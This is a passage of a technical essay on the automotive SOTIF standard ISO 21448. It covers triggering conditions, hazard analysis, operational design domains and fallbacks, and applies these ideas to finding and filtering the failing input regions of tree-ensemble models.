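# Finding and Filtering the Inputs That Make Tabular Models Fail, with the Automotive SOTIF Standard as a Template

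## Hazards without faults, and models built from decision trees

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of automotive safety engineering that deals with vehicle systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed. Its central document is ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2022) gives the example of a car with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the sensors detect a likely collision. On a motorway, the car's software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes although the road is clear. The driver behind may then hit the car, even though no part has failed and the software follows its design.

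Something like this may have happened on American roads. In May 2023 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating reports that Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 were braking for obstacles that were not there. When it later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it listed 347 reported incidents, 24 of them classed as crashes or fires. According to Trucking Dive, some drivers said the braking happened as they approached bridges and overhead signs. Engineers can't tell from such complaints alone whether a broken part or a design weakness caused the braking. They have to find out, because the car industry covers the two under separate standards.

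### The gap that ISO 26262 left

The older standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2011), covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It addresses faults, such as a flipped bit in memory or a software deadlock. Its scope excludes the "nominal performance" of these systems, meaning how well they work when they have no faults. Koopman and Widen (2024) state the premise behind this exclusion in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*: a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

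That premise is reasonable for an airbag, but it fails when a function has to use sensors to perceive its surroundings. As Koopman and Widen point out, not every radar pulse returns, some objects are hidden behind others, and every sensor has a limited range. A system can therefore perceive its surroundings incorrectly even when it is built exactly as designed.

ISO distinguishes weaknesses such as misreading a sign from systematic faults because the measures against them differ, though it allows that a reader could interpret them as such faults. The distinction seems right, because engineers find a fault by comparing the system with its specification. They would find no departure in a classifier that meets its specified error rate, even though it will still misread some signs.

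These weaknesses are also common, at least in test vehicles. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements (moments when a human took over from automated driving) that companies had reported to California for 2021. Insufficiencies of the kind SOTIF covers caused these disengagements five times as often as system faults did. The ratio is rough because the companies' reports varied in detail and were often ambiguous.

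ISO first addressed the gap in 2019 with *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a publicly available specification, which is a lighter kind of document than a full standard. It dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still watches the road. The first full edition replaced it in June 2022. It covered all levels of driving automation, revised the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added a clause on the period after customers start to use the function. A second edition is in preparation. The project page for *Road vehicles* at DIN, the German standards institute, gives a start date of 14 October 2025. ISO's new version entered study as a working draft on 3 July 2026, and its statement of scope is so far unchanged.

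### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 traces a dangerous event from cause to injury in a fixed order. It starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads the software to misidentify the sign. The sign alone is not enough, because cars pass thousands of signs without incident. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) applies the same reasoning to the opposite error, a missed object, where the triggering condition includes both the object and the bad weather or odd appearance that helps to hide it.

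The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness already present in the system, which here is low perception accuracy. This causes an output insufficiency in the affected element, as when the object detector reports a vehicle where there is none. That output, alone or together with poor outputs from other elements, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as hard braking on an empty stretch of road. The braking creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, which here is a collision from behind. Harm, meaning injury to people, also requires a car following closely and a driver who cannot react in time. ISO classes those circumstances as contributing factors and uses "source" only for the hazard.

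Many errors never lead to harm. A detector may miss an obstacle in a single camera frame, and the car can compensate by braking a little harder a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers should therefore specify which patterns of error over time are hazardous, for instance by the total time an obstacle goes undetected as the car approaches.

A functional insufficiency is either a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability, or an insufficiency of specification. The misidentified sign is an example of the first, because the developers wanted the car to tell signs from vehicles and it could not do so reliably enough. ISO's other example is an insufficiency of specification, in which a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign was left out of the specification. A better camera would not fix this, since the developers never said what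 the car should do when it sees the sign.

### How a decision tree divides its inputs

ISO notes that these problems are especially relevant to functions that use machine learning. A learned model may run exactly as its developers built it and still give bad outputs for some inputs. In driving, most of the models that attract attention process camera images. In other fields, many models are tabular, which means their input is one row of named features such as speed, age or temperature. ISO 21448 does not cover tabular models in general, so applying its ideas to them is an analogy. The analogy is worth pursuing because of the structure of one common family of tabular models, those built from decision trees.

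A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature with one fixed number, the threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs.

Suppose a model uses two features to decide whether a car should brake: the car's speed (0 to 120 km/h) and its distance to the object ahead (0 to 100 m). The first tree tests whether the speed is below 50 km/h. If it is, the tree outputs 1. If not, the tree tests whether the distance is below 40 m and outputs 5 if it is, or 2 otherwise.

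This tree has three leaves, each corresponding to a rectangle on a chart of speed against distance. The leaf with the value 5, for example, collects every row with a speed of at least 50 km/h and a distance below 40 m. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call this region the box of the leaf. With more than two features, a box still has a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The output is the same everywhere within a box, so this tree gives the same number for a car at 51 km/h and a car at 119 km/h if both are 30 m from the object.

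A single tree is usually too crude to predict well, so developers combine many into a tree ensemble. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a random forest as an ensemble in which each tree learns independently from a random part of the features, and the model typically averages the outputs. In gradient boosting, which the widely used program XGBoost implements, each new tree learns from the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up the outputs of all the trees.

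Suppose the braking model adds a second tree to the first. The second tree outputs 1 if the distance is at least 20 m. Below 20 m, it outputs 4 if the speed is below 90 km/h and −1 otherwise. A tree can easily learn an odd-looking value like this −1 where the training data hold few examples. The model sums the outputs of the two trees and brakes when the total is at least 5.

| Speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | First tree | Second tree | Total | Decision |
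|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to below 50 | 0 to below 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 | brake |
| 0 to below 50 | 20 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | do not brake |
| 50 to below 90 | 0 to below 20 | 5 | 4 | 9 | brake |
| 90 to 120 | 0 to below 20 | 5 | −1 | 4 | do not brake |
| 50 to 120 | 20 to below 40 | 5 | 1 | 6 | brake |
| 50 to 120 | 40 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 3 | do not brake |

The two trees have three leaves each, which makes nine pairs. Three of the pairs can never occur, because no speed is both below 50 and at least 90, and no distance is both below 20 and at least 40. The other six are the rows of the table, and together they describe the model's behavior completely.

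Suppose the developers require the model to brake at 40 km/h or more whenever an object is less than 30 m ahead. A rule like this, which must hold for every input in a stated domain, is called a property. The table shows two regions where the model violates it. The model does not brake at 90 km/h or more when the object is less than 20 m away, where failing to brake is especially dangerous. It also does not brake between 40 and 50 km/h when the object is 20 to 30 m away. A tester who tried 60, 70 and 80 km/h at short distances would have seen a comfortable total of 9 each time and missed both failures.

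The first failure fills its whole box, but the second takes up only one small corner of a box that runs from standstill to 50 km/h and from 20 to 100 m. The property does not require braking in the rest of that box, so blocking all of it would reject many rows that the model handles acceptably.

### Why an exhaustive search is possible

The same holds for any number of trees and features. A row reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. Rows that reach the same leaves lie in the overlap of those leaves' boxes, which is itself a box. Each tree's output is constant there, so the sum and average of the outputs are constant too. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) states as a lemma that these boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping, and that all inputs in a box share one prediction and one level of confidence. Its example is a loan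 eligibility model with three trees and 24 combinations of paths. One combination covers incomes from 300 to 600, ages below 50 and two of the codes for race, and every applicant in that box gets a positive answer with a confidence of about 0.91.

The infinite set of possible inputs therefore reduces to a finite list of cases, which can in principle all be checked. In practice the list may be enormous. For B trees of equal depth d, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the number of path combinations as 2^(d·B). The largest models in the benchmarks of *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) have 100 trees and a depth of 6, which would allow up to 2^600 combinations, a 181-digit number. Many of these are impossible, like the three pairings above, but the rest are still too many to list one by one. Devos and colleagues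 note that the checking problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Tree ensembles are singled out here because they divide the input space into a finite set of boxes, which Zhao and colleagues contrast with the continuous decision boundaries of deep neural networks. Neural networks pretrained for tables now often beat tree ensembles on accuracy. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that one such network, TabPFN-3, has a better average score than the gradient-boosting program CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting loan default. Trees still win on some datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost leads by 0.819 to 0.792 on the hospital dataset MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on another, eICU.

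Models that score well on ordinary measures can still contain failing boxes. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained XGBoost on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. The model was 82.5% accurate, but it broke all four of the physical rules that Kumar checked over the whole input domain. One rule forbids predicting sliding where the shaking is weak and the nearest free face, such as a riverbank, is more than 2.5 km away. Only four of the 7,291 sites meet that description, so overall accuracy barely measures how the model behaves there.

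When carmakers know about a weakness in a function and cannot remove it, they restrict the function to an operational design domain, the conditions under which they specify it to work. The counterpart for a tabular model would be an input filter, a check placed before the model that diverts listed inputs to a fallback. The filter can work only if someone can find all the failing boxes, list them concisely enough to use, and divert those inputs without also diverting too many that the model would have handled well.

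## How ISO 21448 identifies triggering conditions

Before carmakers can restrict a function, they have to find the conditions that make it dangerous. ISO 21448 gives them a procedure for this search, which starts from two questions about any driving scenario: whether the developers know of it, and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The answers sort all scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number like this:

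| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk in both hazardous areas. They search for scenarios in area 3, and each one they find moves to area 2. They then change the system until it handles the scenario safely, which moves the scenario to area 1. A good search therefore makes area 2 grow at first, so a longer list of known hazards can be a sign of progress.

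Five clauses of the standard carry most of the search:

| Clause | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | the function the developers want | operational design domain, use cases, driving policy, system design |
| 6. Hazards | the specification | hazardous behaviours that need further work, and an acceptance criterion for the risk |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | the design and the hazardous behaviours | a linked list of weaknesses and conditions, and a judgement on whether the system copes |
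| 10. Known scenarios | the scenarios on that list, and a test plan | evidence about the risk left in area 2 |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | a test plan with numerical targets | evidence about the risk left in area 3, and any new scenarios the tests turn up |

Clause 8 covers changes to the system, and Clause 9 covers the test plan. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, developers who find the risk too high at any of these steps modify the system under Clause 8, then update the specification and start again.

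### From specification to acceptance criterion

A hypothetical case in *What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) shows how the early clauses connect. An automated car drives down a straight city street with one lane in each direction and a row of vehicles parked along the side. A pedestrian, hidden from the car between two parked vehicles, is about to step into the road.

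Under Clause 5, the developers write down what the car should do and where. In this case their operational design domain includes straight inner-city roads, parking lanes, stationary vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the assumptions in such a description may be false. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines software that plans a car's path on German motorways. The software's starting specification allowed for temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and wind below about 74 km/h. It also included the assumption that all other vehicles only drive forwards, which is usually but not always true on a motorway.

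Clause 6 concerns what the vehicle might do wrong, whatever the cause. Engineers can apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. For braking, Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive three errors, namely no braking when the car needs it, too little braking, and braking harder than necessary. For the hidden pedestrian, the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time.

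The engineers then rate how severe the harm could be, how often people would be exposed to it and whether those involved could control the situation. They drop a hazardous behaviour if each hazard it creates is either harmless or generally controllable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard's example of unintended emergency braking. The engineers keep this behaviour because it can cause a collision from behind, which is neither harmless nor generally controllable.

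For whatever remains, the developers set an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. In the braking example, the system may not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Developers can estimate the human rate from traffic statistics by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. The comparison is strict in that most needless braking doesn't end in a crash, but generous in that, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, the human rate includes rear-end collisions that emergency braking can't prevent.

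### Searching from both ends

In Clause 7, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, explain that in some of the standard's methods, engineers start from known weaknesses and look for scenarios in which these become dangerous. In others, they start from environmental conditions and consider how each might affect the system.

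Conrad and Schildbach's motorway planner provides examples of both. One known weakness is that it predicts only six seconds ahead. They argue that this would be too short if a stationary queue lay just beyond that horizon, on a stretch with no speed limit and no free lane to move into. A car that brakes at 5 m/s², for instance, needs more than six seconds to stop from any speed above 108 km/h.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from things that can happen on a motorway. If the car suddenly meets ice or oil, the planner's simplified tyre model is no longer accurate, and it may plan a path that the car can't follow. If a vehicle ahead reverses, as sometimes happens in a traffic jam, the planner may find no acceptable path. The specification had assumed that this wouldn't happen, but they identified it as a triggering condition.

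The links between triggering conditions and weaknesses are rarely one to one. Conrad and Schildbach name seven conditions that can leave the planner without a collision-free path, among them a driver going the wrong way and a faster car cutting in. Conversely, one condition, such as a wild boar running onto the road, can leave the planner without a path or make it run out of computing time. Engineers therefore number the entries and record which condition activates which weakness. Without this record, they couldn't tell which hazards a later repair affects.

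For the hidden pedestrian, both directions lead to the same weakness and triggering condition. An engineer who starts from the weakness knows that the car can't correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, and identifies a pedestrian in a hidden area as the triggering condition. An engineer who starts from the environment could ask how the parked vehicles, which are already in the operational design domain, affect the car's view.

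Nolte and colleagues trace the weakness to an insufficiency of specification, because nobody had specified that hidden areas exist and may contain people. They propose adding these areas to the car's model of its surroundings and requiring the car to respond suitably to road users who may be there. The omission would be just as dangerous in a car without machine learning, but a car that uses machine learning also needs training data with hidden areas labelled.

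### Fault trees and STPA

In a case this simple, an engineer can find the pair by thinking about the street, but for larger systems they need a method that keeps track of the possibilities.

To build a fault tree, an engineer puts an unwanted event at the top and branches downwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In functional safety, the causes are typically failed parts. For SOTIF, Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead fill the tree with hazardous patterns of error over time. They model the car and its surroundings and insert deviations from the intended behaviour to see which ones are dangerous. From these they work back to the broadest set of detector errors that would produce the same result. Developers can then limit how often the detector may make such errors.

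STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks at commands instead. It represents the car as a set of controllers that send instructions to other parts and receive feedback from sensors. Graubohm and colleagues applied it to a driverless car that comes too close to pedestrians, in five steps:

1. They named the loss (death or injury) and the hazard (too little distance from pedestrians).
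2. They drew the control structure, with its controllers, actuators, sensors and processes.
3. They listed unsafe control actions by asking of each command what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short.
4. They described loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about.
5. They looked for the triggering conditions behind each scenario.

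For the pedestrian behind the parked vehicles, the unsafe control action might be a braking command that comes too late. In the loss scenario, a van would block the sensors' view, so they would register a clear lane and the planner would not slow the car. The triggering condition would be the part of the scenario that comes from the surroundings, which is a person standing behind the van.

One weakness of STPA is that it doesn't discover hazards, so the engineers have to supply them in step 1. Between steps 1 and 3, Graubohm and colleagues also listed two ways the car could come too close: not braking to a standstill, and leaving its lane towards a pedestrian. They derived 14 unsafe control actions from these two behaviours. If they had forgotten one of the behaviours, they would also have missed every unsafe control action specific to it, and no later step would have revealed the gap.

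They also criticise the standard's own STPA example, which lists causal factors but leaves out the loss scenarios. They think this could severely limit the search, because engineers would consider only the weaknesses they already know about.

### Finding conditions in data

Fault trees and STPA depend on what engineers can imagine. Experience from the road can add triggering conditions that nobody thought of, and ISO 21448 recommends it as one source. But a test fleet records far more scenes than anyone can inspect.

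Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, made an early attempt to narrow down the triggering conditions that make a lidar-based detector miss objects. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each circumstance to whatever it influences. Weather influenced the state of the road and the lighting, which both influenced reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something blocking the view of an object) and truncation (an object cut off at the edge of the view) influenced whether the detector missed the object.

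The team then estimated the network's probabilities by counting. If the training data contained 200 objects with the same combination of occlusion, truncation and reflection, and the detector missed 50 of them, the network's probability of a miss for that combination would be 0.25.

Next they tested the network on the fifth of the data they had set aside. For each object, they looked up the probability the network gave to what had actually happened, then calculated what share of the training objects had a probability at least as low. This share is the p-value, and a value below 5% means the outcome is unusually rare according to the network. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects were this unusual, which is more than chance alone should produce. On average they flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

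Experts reviewed the flagged scenes for conditions the network had left out. Among the scenes with missed objects, they found no new condition in 29 and accepted those as random. They found candidates in 33 others. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer came up five times. The experts also pointed eight times to errors in the data labels, which aren't a driving condition.

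To check a candidate, the team added it to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density as an influence on missed objects lowered the count by about 25%, and adding it as an influence on occlusion lowered the count by about 50%. The experts accepted both links. Adding vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) raised the count by 29%, so an extra variable does not by itself lower it. The experts rejected vehicle activity. Road type remained undecided because the data contained 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from towns.

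These drops show that traffic density helps explain the lidar data, but not that it causes the misses. Adee and colleagues concede that a third factor missing from the network could be responsible. They also couldn't test the cars on trailers, because the data had no labels for them.

*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) uses causal graphs to estimate the effect a condition has. If foggy roads are also emptier than usual, a plain comparison of foggy and clear drives makes fog look less dangerous than it is. If traffic is the only other factor distorting the comparison, engineers can estimate the effect of fog at each level of traffic, then average the results, weighting each level by how common it is overall rather than in fog. An influence missing from the graph can still distort the estimate.

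Newer work generates scenarios instead of waiting for a fleet to encounter them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system of two language models that runs on a single laptop. It generates test scenarios for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. One model proposes layouts, and the other criticises them so that the first can revise them. The researchers used two different models because a single model approved its own proposals too readily.

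A simulator then runs the robot through each layout. If the robot crashes more than 24 times, visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average or has a low success score, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests layouts unlike the recent ones. Afterwards the researchers group the results and read the descriptions to identify which layout features cause these failures. In the standard's terms, they move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. Hodge and colleagues report that the method finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline generators do.

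The paper contrasts this system with pipelines that need recorded failures to start from. SERA, for example, looks for patterns of failure in performance logs and retrieves related scenarios from a database, while another pipeline builds scenarios from crash reports. The new system needs no such record, but it can vary only what its scenario format describes. In this experiment the format covered only obstacles and tiles, so the search could not have found failures caused by poor light or a person walking past.

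### Testing the known and the unknown

Clause 7 ends with a judgement on whether the system's response to the listed conditions is acceptable. If it isn't, the developers go to Clause 8, where one option is to restrict the function. Otherwise, they plan and run the tests.

Clause 10 covers the scenarios on the list. Engineers check the sensors, the planning software and the actuators separately, then the integrated system. They can create the triggering conditions on purpose, in simulation or on a test track. For the hidden pedestrian, they might send a dummy out from between parked vehicles at various distances and record whether the car had slowed enough to stop in time.

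ISO calls an entry on the list a "potential triggering condition" until engineers show that it can set off the hazardous reaction, for example by reproducing the reaction in a test. By that standard, the traffic density in Adee and colleagues' study arguably remains a potential condition, because they linked it to missed objects but not to hazardous behaviour of the whole car.

Clause 11 deals with scenarios that engineers haven't identified. They can't create these on purpose, so they drive long distances under realistic conditions and observe how the system behaves. To decide how far to drive, they turn the acceptance criterion into a validation target, a value they can use to argue that the system meets the criterion.

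For emergency braking, Betschinske and colleagues derive the target as follows. Let A be the highest acceptable number of events per kilometre, and assume that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A system exactly at the limit then has a probability of e^(−A·τ) of driving τ kilometres without an event. The developers want this probability to be no higher than a small number α, so that an unsafe system is unlikely to pass by luck. Solving for the distance gives:

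τ = −ln(α) / A

Suppose human drivers cause one rear-end collision per million kilometres, and the developers choose an α of 5%. The car must then drive about 3 million kilometres without any unintended braking. If it brakes needlessly before that, it fails, and the developers may not keep driving to improve the average, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass.

They can shorten the distance by using what they know about how harm occurs. If only one needless braking in ten leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of needless braking is ten times higher, and 300,000 kilometres are enough. They can also split the system's failure rate into how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does. This helps if measuring the two separately takes less driving, though the result then depends on both estimates.

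Even so, the distances become impractical at higher levels of automation, according to Betschinske and colleagues. The calculation also depends on the route, because three million kilometres on dry motorways would reveal little about driving in snow in a city centre.

### Why the list stays open

A successful distance test puts an upper limit on how often unknown conditions cause trouble, but it doesn't identify those conditions. Area 3 may still contain many scenarios if the car meets them rarely enough. By contrast, six rows of a table covered every input that the two-tree braking model from the previous section could receive.

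No one can draw up such a table for a road. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, since they cannot foresee every situation a car will meet. Adee and colleagues note that new phenomena may appear later even if the original list was sufficient, which is one reason ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release.

ISO 21448 also covers cases where several conditions build up gradually before the system reacts. In these cases, engineers may test each condition alone and still miss the dangerous combination.

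Engineers sometimes know a system's weakness but not the conditions that trigger it. For example, Conrad and Schildbach's planner may fail to find an existing path because of numerical problems in its calculations. They know of no specific circumstance that triggers this failure, so developers can't prevent it by excluding particular conditions from the operational design domain.

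## How operational limits are set around a known weakness

ISO (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, sets two conditions for accepting a system's response to a triggering condition. The probability of a hazardous event must stay below the validation target, and no scenario may be systematically dangerous for a particular vehicle. The second condition covers problems that a fleet average can hide. For example, a roadside structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake too hard may barely affect the average because most cars rarely pass it, but a commuter may pass it twice a day.

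If the response fails either condition, the developers can choose from the four kinds of measure in Clause 8. They can improve the system, for example with a better sensor, a different sensor position or a better algorithm. They can also restrict the function, hand control to the driver, or take steps against misuse, for instance by warning a driver who lets go of the steering wheel.

Restrictions vary in severity. A lane-keeping assistant may steer less when it can't detect the lane clearly. If low afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car may continue on radar and other sensors, with less authority to act. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the car prompts the driver to take over. ISO lists the snowstorm example under restrictions, but it is also a handover, so the two categories overlap.

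Drivers can defeat a restriction through misuse. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, ISO calls this direct misuse because it can itself trigger hazardous behaviour. Falling asleep while supervising the car is indirect misuse, because it doesn't cause the hazardous behaviour but leaves nobody to correct it.

### From heavy rain to a speed limit

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analyse a robot vehicle that drives towards a stationary object and has to stop in time. It looks for obstacles with four lidar sensors and brakes when one comes closer than a minimum distance d:

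d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration and b the braking deceleration. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, assuming the worst case, that it is still accelerating. The last term gives the braking distance. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the robot needs 13.9 + 1 + 25.2, or about 40 m, to stop.

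On wet asphalt, the robot needs more distance to stop than the formula predicts, so it may hit the object. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose that the robot detect rain and use a lower value of b, which makes it brake earlier. If the deceleration falls to 3 m/s², the distance grows to 57 m, and the lidar must be able to see that far in the rain. If it reliably sees only 40 m, the robot can't stop in time from 50 km/h, whatever value of b it uses. Solving the formula for v gives a maximum speed of about 39 km/h for a range of 40 m.

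To turn this into a rule, the developers have to define "heavy rain" in terms a machine can check. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a suitable form, in which each attribute has a unit and a constraint. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues define heavy rain as more than 7.6 mm per hour, so the rule would cap the speed at 39 km/h when rainfall exceeds that rate.

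Small choices of wording can change which conditions a definition covers. The same team defines heavy snow as visibility below 0.5 km *and* precipitation above 5 mm per hour. Wind that blows fallen snow across the road could blind the lidar just as badly, but it wouldn't meet this definition because no new snow is falling.

The rain rule has a similar gap. When the rain stops, the measured rate drops to zero and the rule lifts the cap, but the asphalt is still wet. A limit based on road friction would be closer to the cause of the danger, though the car would then have to estimate friction as it drives.

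### Detecting that the car has reached a limit

A car's location can be as hard to determine as the state of the road. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a hands-off driving function meant only for motorways. A car on a similar road nearby wrongly identifies its location as the motorway and offers the function to the driver, who accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and collides with something.

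To guard against this, they propose that the car combine GPS, camera and radar data at least five times a second into a confidence score for being inside the permitted area. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin a controlled deceleration within 100 ms. Up to 200 ms may pass between scores, so with the 100 ms response time, a car at 120 km/h could travel about 10 m before it responds.

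This rule catches uncertain classifications but not confident mistakes. A car that wrongly classifies its location as the motorway with a score of 0.95 would still offer the function. The proposal therefore also requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is far stricter, because at five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours.

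The numbers are illustrative, and Abbaspour and colleagues expect developers to adjust them after testing. If the measured risk is too high, developers might raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, though this would cause more needless alerts.

### What the operational design domain includes

The rain and motorway rules are both part of an operational design domain. ISO defines this as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function", and explains that "designed" means "specified". The domain is therefore the set of conditions the developers have written down, whether or not the system works well in them. These conditions can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, including its speed. The domain is unlimited only at Level 5, full automation.

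A written domain can permit more than was intended. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) adopts a "permissive assumption", under which a specification that doesn't mention road types allows all of them. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) add that such a specification establishes where a car may drive but not what it must be able to do there.

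Developers therefore have to compare three sets of conditions: those they have specified, those in which the system performs acceptably, and those the car can detect with its sensors. Ideally, the system performs acceptably in all the specified conditions, and the car can detect when it is about to leave them. The examples below show how this can go wrong.

| Mismatch | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
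| The domain includes a condition the system can't handle | wet asphalt after the rain has stopped | the car drives too fast, and a check of the domain finds nothing wrong |
| The domain excludes a condition the car can't recognise | a road that resembles the nearby motorway | the car keeps operating where it shouldn't |
| The domain excludes a condition the system can handle | heavy rain on a road with good grip | the car slows down needlessly |
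| The car wrongly concludes that it has left the domain | spray from a lorry on the rain sensor | the car slows down needlessly |

Keeping the specified domain within what the system can handle is especially difficult with machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often choose a learned model because they can't fully specify its operating conditions. The limits they set for the vehicle, such as a maximum rain rate, may not match the limits of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the result as a region inside the domain that the model doesn't adequately cover, and argues that the system must detect when it is operating there.

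A second learned model could detect inputs in that region, but it would have weaknesses too. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural-network detectors from its method because they would need their own training, assurance and operational design domain.

Someone or something must also enforce the limits. Koopman and Widen argue that safety within defined conditions is not enough for an autonomous vehicle, because some actor must keep it from operating outside them, and by default that actor is the vehicle itself.

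### Fallback and minimal risk condition

When a car leaves its domain or detects a weakness, the driver or the system must either continue driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk when the car can't complete its trip. ISO calls this response the fallback. The definition of a minimal risk condition requires only reduced risk, which is sensible because a car stopped in a motorway lane may still be in danger. The equivalent in functional safety is a safe state.

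| Automation level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | the driver, with the system's help | the driver |
| 3 | the system | a user who is ready to take over |
| 4 and 5 | the system | the system |

Instead of stopping the car, the system can sometimes continue with reduced abilities, which *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) calls degradation. The 39 km/h cap in heavy rain is an example.

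At Level 3, the fallback depends on a person who may have been reading or watching a film. ISO requires that this person be able to intervene within a time appropriate to what they were doing. Its 2019 specification also requires that the handover not create extra risk for the driver.

That is hard because drivers may not know which mode the car is in. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a road study of the Tesla Model S in which some participants thought the car was steering itself when it was controlling only the speed, or when they were driving manually. The team also ran their own motorway test of a BMW 740d. They expected the Level 3 mode to switch off when the driver pressed the accelerator, but it did so only if the driver also touched the steering wheel.

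### When an AI component works only under some conditions

The company that discovers a component's limits often cannot restrict how the car is used. For example, a supplier may build the object detector, while the carmaker decides where the car may drive. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, addresses the case in which an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. According to Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, developers must identify such a case and report it to those developing the surrounding system.

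Setting an operational limit requires finding out where the system meets its requirements. Patel and Jung developed a test for this and applied it to lidar detectors trained on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. Each detector consists of four neural networks that mark cars with three-dimensional boxes, and it reports a car only if at least three networks produce matching boxes. Its uncertainty is measured by a spatial indicator, which rises when the box's predicted position and size differ between networks, and an existence indicator, which rises when the networks' confidence scores for the car are lower.

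The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the planner doesn't react to it. The safety target is that wrong detections make up at most a share α of the accepted ones, averaged over frames (single lidar scans).

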